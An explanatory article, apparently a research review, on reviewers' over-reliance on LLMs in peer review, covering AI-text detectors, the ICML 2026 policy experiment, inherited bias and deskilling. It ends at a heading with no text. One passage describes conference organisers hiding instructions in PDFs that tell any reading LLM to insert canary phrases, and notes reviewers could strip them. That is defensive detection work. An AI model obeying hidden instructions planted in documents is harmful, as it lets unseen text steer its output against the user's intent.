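# Over-reliance on LLM-generated peer reviews: reviewer skill, inherited bias and topic preference

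## What counts as over-reliance on an LLM in peer review?

Peer review is the assessment of a research manuscript by other experts before a journal or conference publishes it. Reviewers read the manuscript, write down what is good and bad about it, and advise the person who decides whether it appears. Nearly all of them do this unpaid. Many now bring in a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and then tune to follow instructions. More than half of the researchers in a recent survey had used AI tools while reviewing, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

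Some LLM use in peer review is harmless, such as correcting the grammar of a review that the reviewer wrote in a second language. A reviewer who uploads the manuscript, asks for a review and submits the output has handed over the whole job. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two.

### How a paper gets its verdict

At a journal, an editor runs peer review. Under Springer Nature's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*, the editor first decides whether a submission merits review, then normally recruits at least two independent experts. They answer open questions in prose: whether the work has flaws that should prohibit publication, whether the statistical tests are appropriate, and whether the conclusions hold up. The editor reads the reports and decides, and one reviewer's concern can be enough for rejection. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also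 leaves the decision with the editor. Its *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* does not oblige a journal to follow its reviewers' recommendations, whether they are to accept or reject.

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, which receive thousands of papers by a single deadline. Three of the largest are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. For 2026, ICML gave reviewers four weeks. They summarize each paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and rate its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). They also ask the authors questions, recommend an outcome from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and state their confidence on a five-point scale. After the authors reply, reviewers can change their minds.

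The decision then passes to an area chair, a senior researcher who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS tells its area chairs to focus on the comments rather than the scores. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs compare decisions across area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the conference, make any remaining decisions. The 2021 meeting had more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs and four program chairs for 9,122 submissions (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). At that scale, hardly anyone above the reviewers can read every paper closely, so much of the decision depends on what the reviewers write.

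### What reviewing is for

The obvious purpose of peer review is to filter papers. Springer Nature says reports are mainly meant to give editors what they need to make a fair decision. Reviewing should also improve papers, including rejected ones, whose authors can fix the weaknesses and submit elsewhere. ICML asks for "actionable feedback" for the same reason.

Peer review guidelines give less space to training. ICMJE encourages editors to share reviewers' comments with one another so they can learn from them, and it allows a reviewer to get help from a trainee if the reviewer acknowledges it. Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing. Reviewing also gives them practice in finding the weak step in someone else's argument and deciding how much it matters.

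An LLM can serve some of these purposes but not others. It might filter papers well and give authors useful advice while the student who signed the review learns nothing from it.

### Five uses of an LLM on one invented paper

Suppose a team submits a paper on a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They report 94% accuracy, against 89% for the best earlier system. They mention in one sentence of an appendix that they split the images at random into training and test sets. But most patients had several X-rays, so images of the same person ended up in both sets. The program may have learned partly to recognise patients instead of disease, in which case the 94% could overstate its accuracy on new patients. This flaw should decide whether the paper is accepted, and a reviewer will find it only by reading the appendix and knowing what to look for.

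When a reviewer finds a flaw, writes a paragraph about it and has an LLM tidy the English, every judgement is still hers. She has to check that the edited version means the same thing, for instance that "this invalidates the main result" has not become "this may affect the main result".

A reviewer can ask an LLM to explain parts of a paper, such as what an unfamiliar accuracy measure means or how the earlier system worked, if she still reads the paper and forms her own view. She relies on it too much if she asks how the paper divides its data, is told "into separate training and test sets", and never opens the appendix. That answer is true but incomplete, so she misses the flaw in the split that the appendix reveals.

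A reviewer writes a complete review, then asks an LLM which parts are vague or unsupported. The LLM flags that her remark about originality cites no earlier work, and she adds a reference. This would become over-reliance if the LLM also called her main criticism too harsh and she softened it without rechecking the paper's appendix.

*Suggesting criticisms.* Before forming a view, the reviewer asks the LLM for the paper's weaknesses. It lists data from only two hospitals, no comparison with a well-known older method, no figures on running time, and a confusing diagram. The comparison is in the appendix, so that criticism is false, and she will remove it if she checks each item. But checking the list will not reveal the repeated patients, because the LLM did not mention them.

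The LLM writes the whole review, including the summary, the criticisms and a recommendation of 4 (weak accept). If the reviewer takes her duty seriously, she still has nearly all the work to do. In practice she may change a few words and submit.

The first three uses normally produce an AI-assisted review, in which the judgement is the reviewer's own. The last produces an AI-drafted review, in which the criticisms and wording come mainly from an LLM, whoever signs it. Using criticisms suggested by an LLM can produce either kind, depending on how many of the final points the reviewer found on her own. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, calls the boundary between assistance and authorship "thin", and the X-ray example supports this.

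Over-reliance is accepting an LLM's assessment without the checking needed to catch its errors. It can happen in any of the five uses, though much more easily in the last two. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews into single criticisms and asked scientists whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the evidence behind it was sufficient. These questions are a reasonable standard for checking the criticisms an LLM produces, but they don't cover what it left out. The only way to check for omissions is to read the paper with one's own questions in mind, which is most of the work the LLM was meant to save.

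Conference rules draw a slightly different line. In 2026, ICML assigned each reviewer either a ban on LLMs or a permissive policy that allows them for polishing and for clarifying questions. Even the permissive policy forbids "delegation of judgement and critique", so reviewers may not ask an LLM for strengths and weaknesses, an outline, questions for the authors or even a summary. It doesn't list feedback on a finished draft as either allowed or forbidden. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM to generate or edit any of their text to disclose it and also file their original, self-written assessment.

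These rules are meant to ensure that reviewers form their own judgement first, but they match the definition of over-reliance only roughly. A reviewer who asks an LLM for criticisms, verifies them all and reads the appendix breaks ICML's rule without over-relying on the LLM. A reviewer can also over-rely while following the rule, by trusting a wrong explanation from the LLM.

### Noise, inaccuracy and bias

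Both LLMs and people can judge papers badly in several ways. Noise is chance variation, such as when the same paper gets a 3 from one reviewer and a 5 from another, or different scores from the same LLM on two runs. Inaccuracy is getting the paper wrong, by overlooking the repeated patients or by complaining that a comparison is missing when it is there. An LLM that overlooks the repeated patients on every run is inaccurate but not noisy. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as scoring medical-imaging papers half a point below equally sound papers on language.

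Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, offer a way to see some of this in numbers. They were program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, and they modelled about 6,000 review scores from that year as

score = *f* + *b* + *e*

where *f* is the part of a paper's quality on which reviewers agree, *b* is one reviewer's general leniency or severity, and *e* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that particular paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. Leniency is a mild bias, since chairs can estimate it and subtract it. With *b* gone, the other two parts are nearly equal, so about half of the variation in scores comes from opinion that other reviewers do not share.

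Some of *e* is expertise, because one reviewer knows about repeated X-rays and another does not. For authors, it still acts like noise, since they cannot choose who reads their paper. Averaging three reviews partly cancels the reviewers' whims if those are unrelated, but it does not remove a bias that all three share. Subtracting each reviewer's overall leniency does not remove a preference for one kind of paper over another.

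Agreement also does not prove that the judges are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree and still be wrong if both chose papers by their number of references. They add that, since some errors are inevitable, some variation may be welcome because it can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time.

### How often two human committees disagree

Complaints about LLM reviewers need to be weighed against how often human reviewers disagree, which NeurIPS has measured twice. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees reached opposite decisions on 43, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees that any paper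 had a duplicate. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have split the committees on 35.1% of the papers, so the process does better than chance, though by less than most authors would hope. Much of the disagreement concerns borderline papers. When the 2021 organisers asked chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the responses described a paper that could have gone either way. Counting such near misses as agreement, based on the area chairs' notes, lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. However, for 24 papers, one committee unanimously favoured acceptance and the other unanimously favoured rejection. The measured disagreement rate may also be somewhat inaccurate because some authors put their effort into answering only the friendlier set of reviews.

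There is little sign that the rate of disagreement between committees has changed much since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) simulated pairs of committees from public ICLR scores for 2017 to 2025 and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. The work is exploratory. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, below the actual 26.6% (excluding withdrawn papers). The true rate at ICLR may therefore be a little higher than estimated.

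The 23% disagreement rate between two human committees is easy to misuse as a baseline for LLM reviewers. An LLM could roughly match it by rejecting every paper, because committees accept fewer than a quarter of papers. Agreement on accepted papers is a better measure, and a second human committee accepts about half of the papers the first accepted.

Human accuracy is harder to measure because there is no answer key. Cortes and Lawrence used later citations as a rough substitute. They found no significant correlation between review scores and citations among accepted papers, but they did find one among the rejected papers they could trace to other outlets. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

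### Skill loss and inherited preference

One worry about LLM use is deskilling, where people lose an ability or never acquire it because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. Handing mental work to an outside aid, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, is often sensible, but it may be a bad idea in reviewing, because searching for a paper's weak point builds the skill. A student who always starts from an LLM's list might check every item carefully, and so never over-rely, but still not learn to find the repeated patients alone. That student would then be less able to notice when an LLM misses such a flaw.

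The other worry is inherited bias, a systematic preference that a model acquires from its training text or from the human ratings used to tune it. In reviewing, this could appear as topic bias, where papers on a subject or method score higher or lower than their quality warrants, or as a preference for certain authors or writing styles. Human reviewers have such preferences too, but a paper usually gets several reviewers whose preferences differ. If the same model drafts two of a paper's three reviews, its preference counts twice, and the area chair sees what looks like two experts agreeing. Across a whole conference, this could repeatedly disadvantage the same kinds of paper.

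## How much do reviewers already use LLMs, and does it change their verdicts?

Lost skill and inherited bias both matter more as LLMs draft more reviews. Estimates of LLM use in reviewing range from about 1.5% of reviews to more than half, mostly because researchers count different things. Measuring whether that use changes reviewers' conclusions is harder. ICML's organisers ran a randomised experiment on part of this question in 2026 and found almost no difference in scores or decisions. However, they compared rules about LLM use, and many reviewers broke them.

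### Counting AI-drafted reviews

The earliest large estimates cover reviews from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. In 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had substantially modified, beyond simple edits, between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four computer science conferences, including ICLR and NeurIPS. Their method infers the mixture of human and LLM text from word frequencies across thousands of reviews, so it estimates a share for the whole collection but does not label individual reviews.

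ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can examine all of them. In November 2025, as authors complained online about reviews that looked machine-written, a researcher offered a bounty for an analysis of the whole conference. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, took up the offer. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that the company's detector labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) put the conference's total at 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. Emi's estimate and the one from Liang's team do not show a trend, because Liang's team measured a share of text and Emi counted whole reviews.

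Most journals keep their reviews private, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The economist Joshua Gans guesses that about half the reviews he recently received from journals were substantially or entirely AI-generated. He ran the five reports on one paper through Pangram's detector, which flagged two as wholly AI-generated, including the most favourable of the five, and a third as AI-generated apart from its opening summary. This is one author's experience, and he was already suspicious when he ran the test.

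### What a text detector can see

Some detectors measure how predictable a text's wording is. An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing likely next words, so its prose tends to be more predictable to another LLM than a person's. Other detectors, including the commercial ones Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on large amounts of human text alongside LLM versions of the same material.

All of them analyze wording, so none can identify where a criticism came from. For example, the reviewer who found the repeated patients in the X-ray paper made every judgement in her review herself, then had an LLM tidy her English. Because the LLM chose many of the final words, her review has the regularities of LLM prose, and a detector may classify it as AI-generated. A detector may also classify a review as human-written when its author took a list of weaknesses from an LLM and put it in her own words.

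In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors make the first mistake. They started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote for conferences in 2017 or earlier, before LLMs could have helped. For the same papers, they had LLMs write reviews from scratch, expand a human reviewer's main points into a full review, or polish a human review without changing its meaning. Using several models and many prompts, they collected 50,156 reviews and tested five detectors on them.

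Pangram caught 98.3% of the reviews that LLMs wrote from scratch, and GPTZero caught 95.8%. On untouched human reviews, Pangram made no errors and GPTZero labelled 1% as AI. These results may slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the old reviews are public and the companies may have trained on them. Pangram labelled 3.1% of polished human reviews as AI and GPTZero 3.4%, even though both could have labelled them "mixed". LLM translation produced similar errors, but Grammarly-style corrections did not. Fast-DetectGPT, the best open-source detector, caught only 70% of the fully generated reviews and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

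An error rate of 3% is far too high to justify punishing people. NeurIPS had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, and if reviewers had polished all of them, about 2,250 would lead to false accusations. Saha and colleagues tried to improve detection by using the manuscript, for instance by comparing each review with LLM-written reviews of the same paper. Fully generated reviews resembled the LLM versions more on average, but the ranges overlapped too much to judge any single review.

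The same error has much less effect on the overall count. Suppose an LLM polished every ICLR review it did not write, and Pangram's error rates in this test carry over to ICLR. Fully generated reviews would still have to make up about 19% of the total for Pangram to report Emi's figure of 21%.

Reviews that start from human notes are a bigger uncertainty. In Saha and colleagues' test, the main points averaged 163 words and the LLM's expanded version 679. A reviewer who works like this supplies the criticisms but little of the wording, and the LLM, which also has the paper, may add criticisms of its own. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes reviews in which AI played only a partial role. Emi ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022 and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated, but this doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because those reviews predate ChatGPT and so contain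 no LLM-polished or LLM-expanded text. NeurIPS organisers, who used Pangram on papers instead of reviews, took a score of 100% to mean substantial AI use in many parts of a text, and warned against concluding that AI wrote all of it.

ICLR's organisers were also wary of LLM detectors, calling their accuracy "far from perfect". They ran two on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs then treated the flag as one sign of a poor review, much like a very short length.

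The ICLR figure probably means that an LLM wrote most of the words in roughly a fifth of the reviews. It is less clear how many of those reviewers also took their judgement from the LLM.

### Do reviews with LLM text reach different verdicts?

Emi found that the average score rose with the amount of AI text in the review. He argued that if reviewers had used LLMs only to phrase their own opinions, the average would have been the same regardless of the amount of AI text, so many must be letting LLMs judge the papers too.

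Using an LLM may lead reviewers to give higher scores, perhaps because LLMs are lenient toward weak papers. But the reviewers who use LLMs may be less expert, or busier and less inclined to start a dispute, and such reviewers might have given higher scores without an LLM.

Baumann and colleagues tested how well review scores predicted the final decisions on 8,015 ICLR papers, each with at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one with human involvement. They averaged the scores from each kind of review separately and measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.822 for reviews with human involvement and 0.710 for fully AI-generated ones.

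The gap probably overstates the difference in judgement between human and AI reviews. ICLR papers have about four reviews each, and only a fifth of reviews are AI-generated, so the human average usually rests on more reviews and is less noisy. ICLR's area chairs also knew which reviews the detectors had flagged and may have discounted them when deciding, which would partly explain why the AI scores predict decisions poorly.

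In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona and colleagues (2025) matched ICLR 2024 papers that had received an AI-assisted review with similar papers that had not. The first group's acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher, and the gap was 4.9 points among borderline papers. The researchers identified AI-assisted reviews with a detector, so the label also covers reviews drafted by AI.

Unlike a plain comparison, matching removes differences in whatever the researchers matched on, but it cannot remove differences they had no data on, such as how generous a reviewer is by temperament. If generous reviewers use LLMs more often, papers with AI-assisted reviews would do better even if the LLM changed nothing. Detector mistakes probably have the opposite effect, because mislabelled reviews make the two groups more alike and shrink the gap between them. The study therefore shows that AI-assisted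 reviews were associated with better outcomes for similar papers, but not whether the reason was the LLM or the kind of reviewer who uses one.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

Assigning LLM use at random would show whether it changes reviewers' verdicts. ICML came closest to this by randomly assigning the rules on LLM use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from the conference, which had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers.

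ICML's main track applied either a ban on LLMs or a permissive policy that allowed them to help with reading and polishing but not with judgement. Authors could insist on the ban, and did for 29.4% of papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% were happy with either. The organisers randomised the policy in two ways, and only where this did not override anyone's choice.

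Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy, they first moved a random 10% to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review those 1,686 papers. The other 15,191 could have reviewers under either policy, so the two groups differ less than you would expect from the names of the policies.

They also randomised the reviewers who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use, with 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Because 940 papers received at least one review from each group, the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper under different rules.

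| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Same paper, permissive minus ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not compared |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chairs' rating of review quality (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

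The differences in acceptance, mean score and mean confidence are all small enough that they could be due to chance. The permissive policy produced reviews that were 5.5% to 7% longer, or a few dozen words.

Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher on the papers under the permissive policy, but about half of that gap disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. The adjustment matters because evaluators in a NeurIPS 2022 experiment gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. The comparison within the same paper, which had ratings for 560 papers, found no difference in quality. Area chairs rate how good a review looks to them, and nobody in Kim and colleagues' experiment checked whether the criticisms were correct.

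### How many reviewers kept to the rules

The meaning of these results depends on how differently the two groups behaved. There are three measures of that, and they disagree.

ICML's organisers tested whether reviewers who were barred from using LLMs had used them anyway. They hid instructions in each PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its output. They drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of about 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban contained the phrases. People checked every flagged review by hand. The estimated chance of even one false alarm among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban was 1 in 10,000.

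As a penalty, the conference rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", authors who must review in return for submitting, and deleted the offending reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

The trap mostly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer. A reviewer who knows about it can remove the hidden instructions, and the organisers say the trap was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. LLMs also sometimes ignore the instructions, although most models followed them over 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the researcher Atito calls the method a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and co-authored the detector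 study by Saha and colleagues, defends it there as "viable and feasible".

For the second measure, Kim and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on 500 reviews from each group of randomised reviewers. The third was an anonymous survey in July 2026, with 1,486 responses.

| Measure of LLM use at ICML 2026 | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both hidden phrases appear in the review | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |
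| Reviewer reports using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram labels the review AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey probably understates use under the ban. The researchers did not invite people whom the conference had caught, and reviewers with the top "Gold" award made up 41% of those who answered the question about awards but only 25% of all reviewers. Some people may have been reluctant to admit using LLMs. The detector may overstate violations, since "mixed" can include light editing, and the ban made an exception for ordinary spelling and grammar checkers. Still, a large minority of reviewers under the ban, perhaps half, very likely used LLMs.

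Breaking the permissive policy was common too. Of the 425 respondents who had worked under it, 36.5% reported at least one use that it explicitly forbade. About 24% had brainstormed feedback or questions with an LLM, 16% had drafted an outline or parts of the review, and 15% had asked for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Others reported uses that the policy did not mention, most commonly checking technical correctness (41%). Expanding notes into full text, the case that detectors handle worst, was reported by 23%.

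Respondents who admitted to doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they could not tell which uses were acceptable. One said they had sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

### How much the null result rules out

Kim and colleagues correctly point out that the assigned policy changed how much reviewers used LLMs, so non-compliance cannot fully explain the near-identical scores. But the change was modest. Detected use differed by about 13 percentage points between the randomised groups of reviewers and about 22 points between the randomised groups of papers.

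The effect of LLM use on scores could be larger than the difference between the policies, because the permissive policy increased the share of reviews with LLM text by only 22 percentage points. If LLM text raised a review's score by *d*, a paper's average score would rise by 0.22 × *d*. The measured difference in average score was about 0.01, and chance could account for roughly 0.04 either way. Dividing by 0.22 gives a plausible range for *d* from about 0.1 points lower to a little over 0.2 points higher on the six-point scale. This rough calculation assumes that Pangram's labels are right and that the policy affected scores only through LLM use. On those assumptions, the experiment rules out a large average effect of the mixture of uses that ICML reviewers made, most of it polishing and help with reading.

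The comparison between the two policies is much less informative about reviews drafted entirely by an LLM. Even the permissive policy forbade them, so neither group should have contained any. The hidden phrases are the best sign of pasted text, and they appeared in 2.9% of reviews under one policy and 1.5% under the other. If the share of fully drafted reviews differed by just those 1.4 percentage points, drafting would change the gap between the groups' average scores by only about 0.01, even if every drafted review scored a whole point too high.

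The effect on decisions is similarly uncertain, since the published percentages are compatible with the permissive policy lowering acceptance by nearly three percentage points or raising it by nearly two. The effect is also hard to compare directly with the 3.1 points that Russo Latona and colleagues found, because they compared papers that had an AI-assisted review with papers that had none, and nearly all ICML papers had at least one. Pangram labelled 58.8% of reviews as human-written on the papers that the organisers moved to the ban, against 37.0% on the papers left under the permissive policy. If each paper had four independent reviews, all four would be human-written for about 12% of papers in the first group and 2% in the second.

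Averages can also hide a change in which papers get in. Suppose LLM use led reviewers to score papers on language models slightly higher and papers on optimisation theory slightly lower. The mean score and the acceptance rate could stay the same while the conference accepted different papers. An inherited bias would work this way, and Kim and colleagues' comparisons of overall scores and acceptance rates were not designed to detect it.

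The experiment is strong evidence on whether permitting limited LLM use raises a conference's scores or changes its acceptance rate. Both barely changed at ICML in 2026. For a conference deciding whether to permit such use, this matters more than the effect of fully LLM-drafted reviews. Measuring that effect would require a different experiment, in which reviewers draft with an LLM on some papers and not on others.

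### What reviewers say it does for them

Most reviewers who used LLMs thought they helped. About 650 reviewers in the ICML survey answered each question about the effects. Of these, 76.3% said an LLM had reduced the time they spent, 12.5% said it took longer, and 76.2% thought their reviews were better. Area chairs who used LLMs gave broadly similar answers. Nearly half of those who explained what they had used them for mentioned combining the views of different reviewers, so LLMs are also used at the next stage of the decision.

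The survey and experimental results on reviewers' confidence do not obviously agree. In the survey, 57.2% of LLM users said they had become more confident in their evaluations and 3.8% less. In the randomised comparison, reviewers' stated confidence was the same under both policies. The discrepancy may be partly because the groups differed too little in actual LLM use. But reviewers also misjudge themselves. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier computer science study which found that reviewers' stated confidence did not correlate with the quality of their reviews.

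Most respondents (68.6%) reported no change in how much they felt the review was theirs, while 20.3% felt more ownership and 11.1% felt less. Kim and colleagues suggest that people mean different things by "ownership". Some respondents thought a review was theirs if they could defend every claim in it, while others thought the analysis had to have started with them. A reviewer who carefully checks an LLM's criticisms and signs them owns the review only in the first sense. The second sense is the one that bears on whether reviewers still form their own critiques.

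Among respondents who used LLMs, 83.7% said they read and verified the output "very" or "extremely" carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. If these answers are accurate, over-reliance is less common than the detector figures might suggest. But the respondents were volunteers describing their own diligence, and even careful checking would not catch what the LLM left out.

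Nearly half of the reviewers had not used an LLM. Most of them gave the rules as a reason, and about a fifth doubted that LLMs could do the job, saying that LLM criticisms were generic or liable to be made up. Another 22% wanted to protect their independent judgement.

### LLM feedback on a finished review

In 2025, ICLR tried having LLMs comment on reviews after reviewers had written them (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*). Once a reviewer submitted a review, a chain of LLMs read it alongside the paper and looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional language. Two models proposed suggestions, and others merged, criticised and formatted them. The reviewer received the result privately by email and could ignore it. For example, when a reviewer wrote that a paper did not seem suitable for ICLR,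 the system suggested explaining which aspects did not fit.

The organisers ran this as a randomised experiment on more than 20,000 reviews. Thakkar and colleagues found that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised versions were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version was which judged them more informative. The experiment also increased discussion between authors and reviewers. James Zou, a computer scientist who worked on the experiment, says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that LLMs are best at catching checkable problems, such as a number in a table that does not match the text, and weaker at judging novelty and significance.

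Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers and interviewed nine about their experience with the feedback. Reviewers found it relevant on average, though not particularly constructive, and were willing to use such a tool again. Several called it generic, and one compared it to a checklist. Another resented getting criticism of a review that was already finished.

Most of the revisions respondents described added explanation, made the wording clearer or gave the authors something specific to do. "Some language changes, but not my decisions", one wrote. On average, respondents did not feel that the tool had reduced their ownership of the review or their accountability for it. Chen and colleagues conclude that feedback at this stage changes how reviewers express their judgement but not the judgement itself. Respondents wanted help with the hard parts of reviewing, such as tracing whether an idea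 was new, which may be why they found the feedback less useful than the organisers had hoped.

The sample was small, and 56.9% of respondents had revised a review, about twice the rate in the full experiment. Reviewers with more experience were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30). They may have had less to fix or trusted their own judgement more. Novices may have revised because the advice was good, in which case the tool was teaching them something. Or they may have revised because the advice came from a machine, which would be an early sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A survey of 51 people is too small to distinguish these explanations.

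## Can AI drafting weaken a reviewer's skill, and has it?

An LLM can probably weaken a reviewer's skill if it does the work that would have built or maintained that skill. Whether this has happened is unknown, because no published study appears to have tested how well reviewers work without AI before and after a period of using it. The nearest evidence, from students, programmers, doctors and paid volunteers, suggests that people who let an AI do a task tend to do worse alone afterwards, while those who use it for explanations or hints mostly do not.

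### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Reviewing combines several skills, and the X-ray paper requires all of them. The reviewer starts by reconstructing the argument. The paper's claim to beat the best earlier system holds only if the test images come from patients whose images weren't used to train the program. This assumption isn't in the paper, but a reviewer who writes the argument out for herself is likely to notice it.

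She then has to check the method in the appendix and recognize that, when a patient has several X-rays, a random split can put that patient in both the training and test sets. She also has to know the literature well enough to judge whether the idea is new and whether the earlier system's 89% came from a test that kept patients separate, which would make the comparison unfair. She may have six complaints, and she must rank them, because the repeated patients could justify rejection while the confusing diagram takes an afternoon to fix. When the authors reply that other papers split their images the same way, she has to defend her verdict or change it.

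How much of this she practises depends on what she asks the LLM to do.

| What the LLM does | What the reviewer still practises | What goes unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| Polishes a finished review | All five skills | Only the wording |
| Explains parts of the paper | Checking the method, ranking flaws, defending the verdict | Some of the reconstruction, and some of the literature if it also describes earlier work |
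| Comments on a finished review | All five skills, before the comments arrive | Finding the weak points in her own review |
| Suggests criticisms | Checking the suggested points, defending the verdict | Searching for flaws, and much of the ranking and the literature |
| Writes the whole review | Whatever she does while checking it | Possibly all five skills |

The order of work also matters, because a reviewer who reads the paper and writes down her objections before asking an LLM for its list has already practised finding flaws herself. One respondent to the ICML survey was stricter, advising reviewers to "form all evaluations independently first" and then to use the LLM only for the wording.

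Reviewers who use LLMs may already be doing less to place work in its literature. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), which covers ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and NeurIPS reviews from 2016 to 2024, reports that LLM-assisted reviews mention originality less and emphasise other aspects more. The paper suggests that reviewers who use LLMs may lack a clear framework for judging originality. An LLM working from a PDF may also just write more about what is in the PDF, so a reviewer whose review doesn't discuss originality may still be able to judge it.

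### How the skill could go

The simplest way AI drafting could weaken a reviewer's skill is through cognitive offloading. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, draws on what learning scientists call desirable difficulties. Practice that feels harder, because learners must recall things, monitor themselves and correct their own errors, often produces more durable learning than smooth practice. If so, the effort of working out what a paper claims is part of a reviewer's training, and an LLM summary removes it. Some offloading is harmless, such as looking up the definition of an accuracy measure, because the effort saved would not have made anyone a better reviewer. But a reviewer who asks an LLM whether the data split is sound misses practice in a skill that reviewing requires.

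Anchoring is the tendency of a first judgement to pull later ones towards it. If a reviewer reads an LLM's four criticisms before she opens the paper, she will probably read it with those four points in mind, and if the LLM proposed a score of 4, a 2 may look extreme. This can happen even if she checks all four criticisms carefully, and it leaves her without practice in finding her own.

Automation bias involves a conflict between the machine and other evidence. For example, a reviewer may read the appendix and suspect that the same patients are in both the training and test sets, then ask the LLM, which answers that the sets are separate. If she drops the point, she has deferred to the LLM over what she read. Doing this once spoils one review, but if she does it for years, she may also stop trusting her own doubts, because she never pursues them far enough to learn which were justified.

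People don't always defer to AI, though. Chen and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. One of their interviewees, who had reviewed more than 50 papers, was more inclined to trust the finished review than the AI's comments on it. No experiment appears to have measured anchoring or automation bias in reviewers who read an LLM's critique.

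Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. They are also a large part of the reviewing workforce. In Chen and colleagues' survey of ICLR reviewers, 46 of 51 respondents were at bachelor's, master's or PhD-student level. Beginners may also use AI more. In a survey of 1,645 researchers that the publisher Frontiers reports in *AI in peer review*, 61% of reviewers with up to five years' experience use AI regularly, compared with 45% of those with 15 years or more.

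Testing reviewers before and after a period of AI drafting can show that experts have lost skill, but it can miss beginners' failure to develop it. On a test with ten planted flaws, an experienced reviewer might find seven before a year of AI drafting and five after it, which is a loss. A new PhD student might go from two to three over the same year, which looks like progress even if the student would have reached five by reviewing unaided. Only a comparison with students who worked unaided would reveal that shortfall.

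The remedies probably differ as well. An expert whose skill has declined still remembers how to look for a flaw and may recover with practice. A novice who has only ever edited LLM drafts would have to learn this for the first time, and may not realise that they lack the skill.

### Checking an AI review takes the same skill

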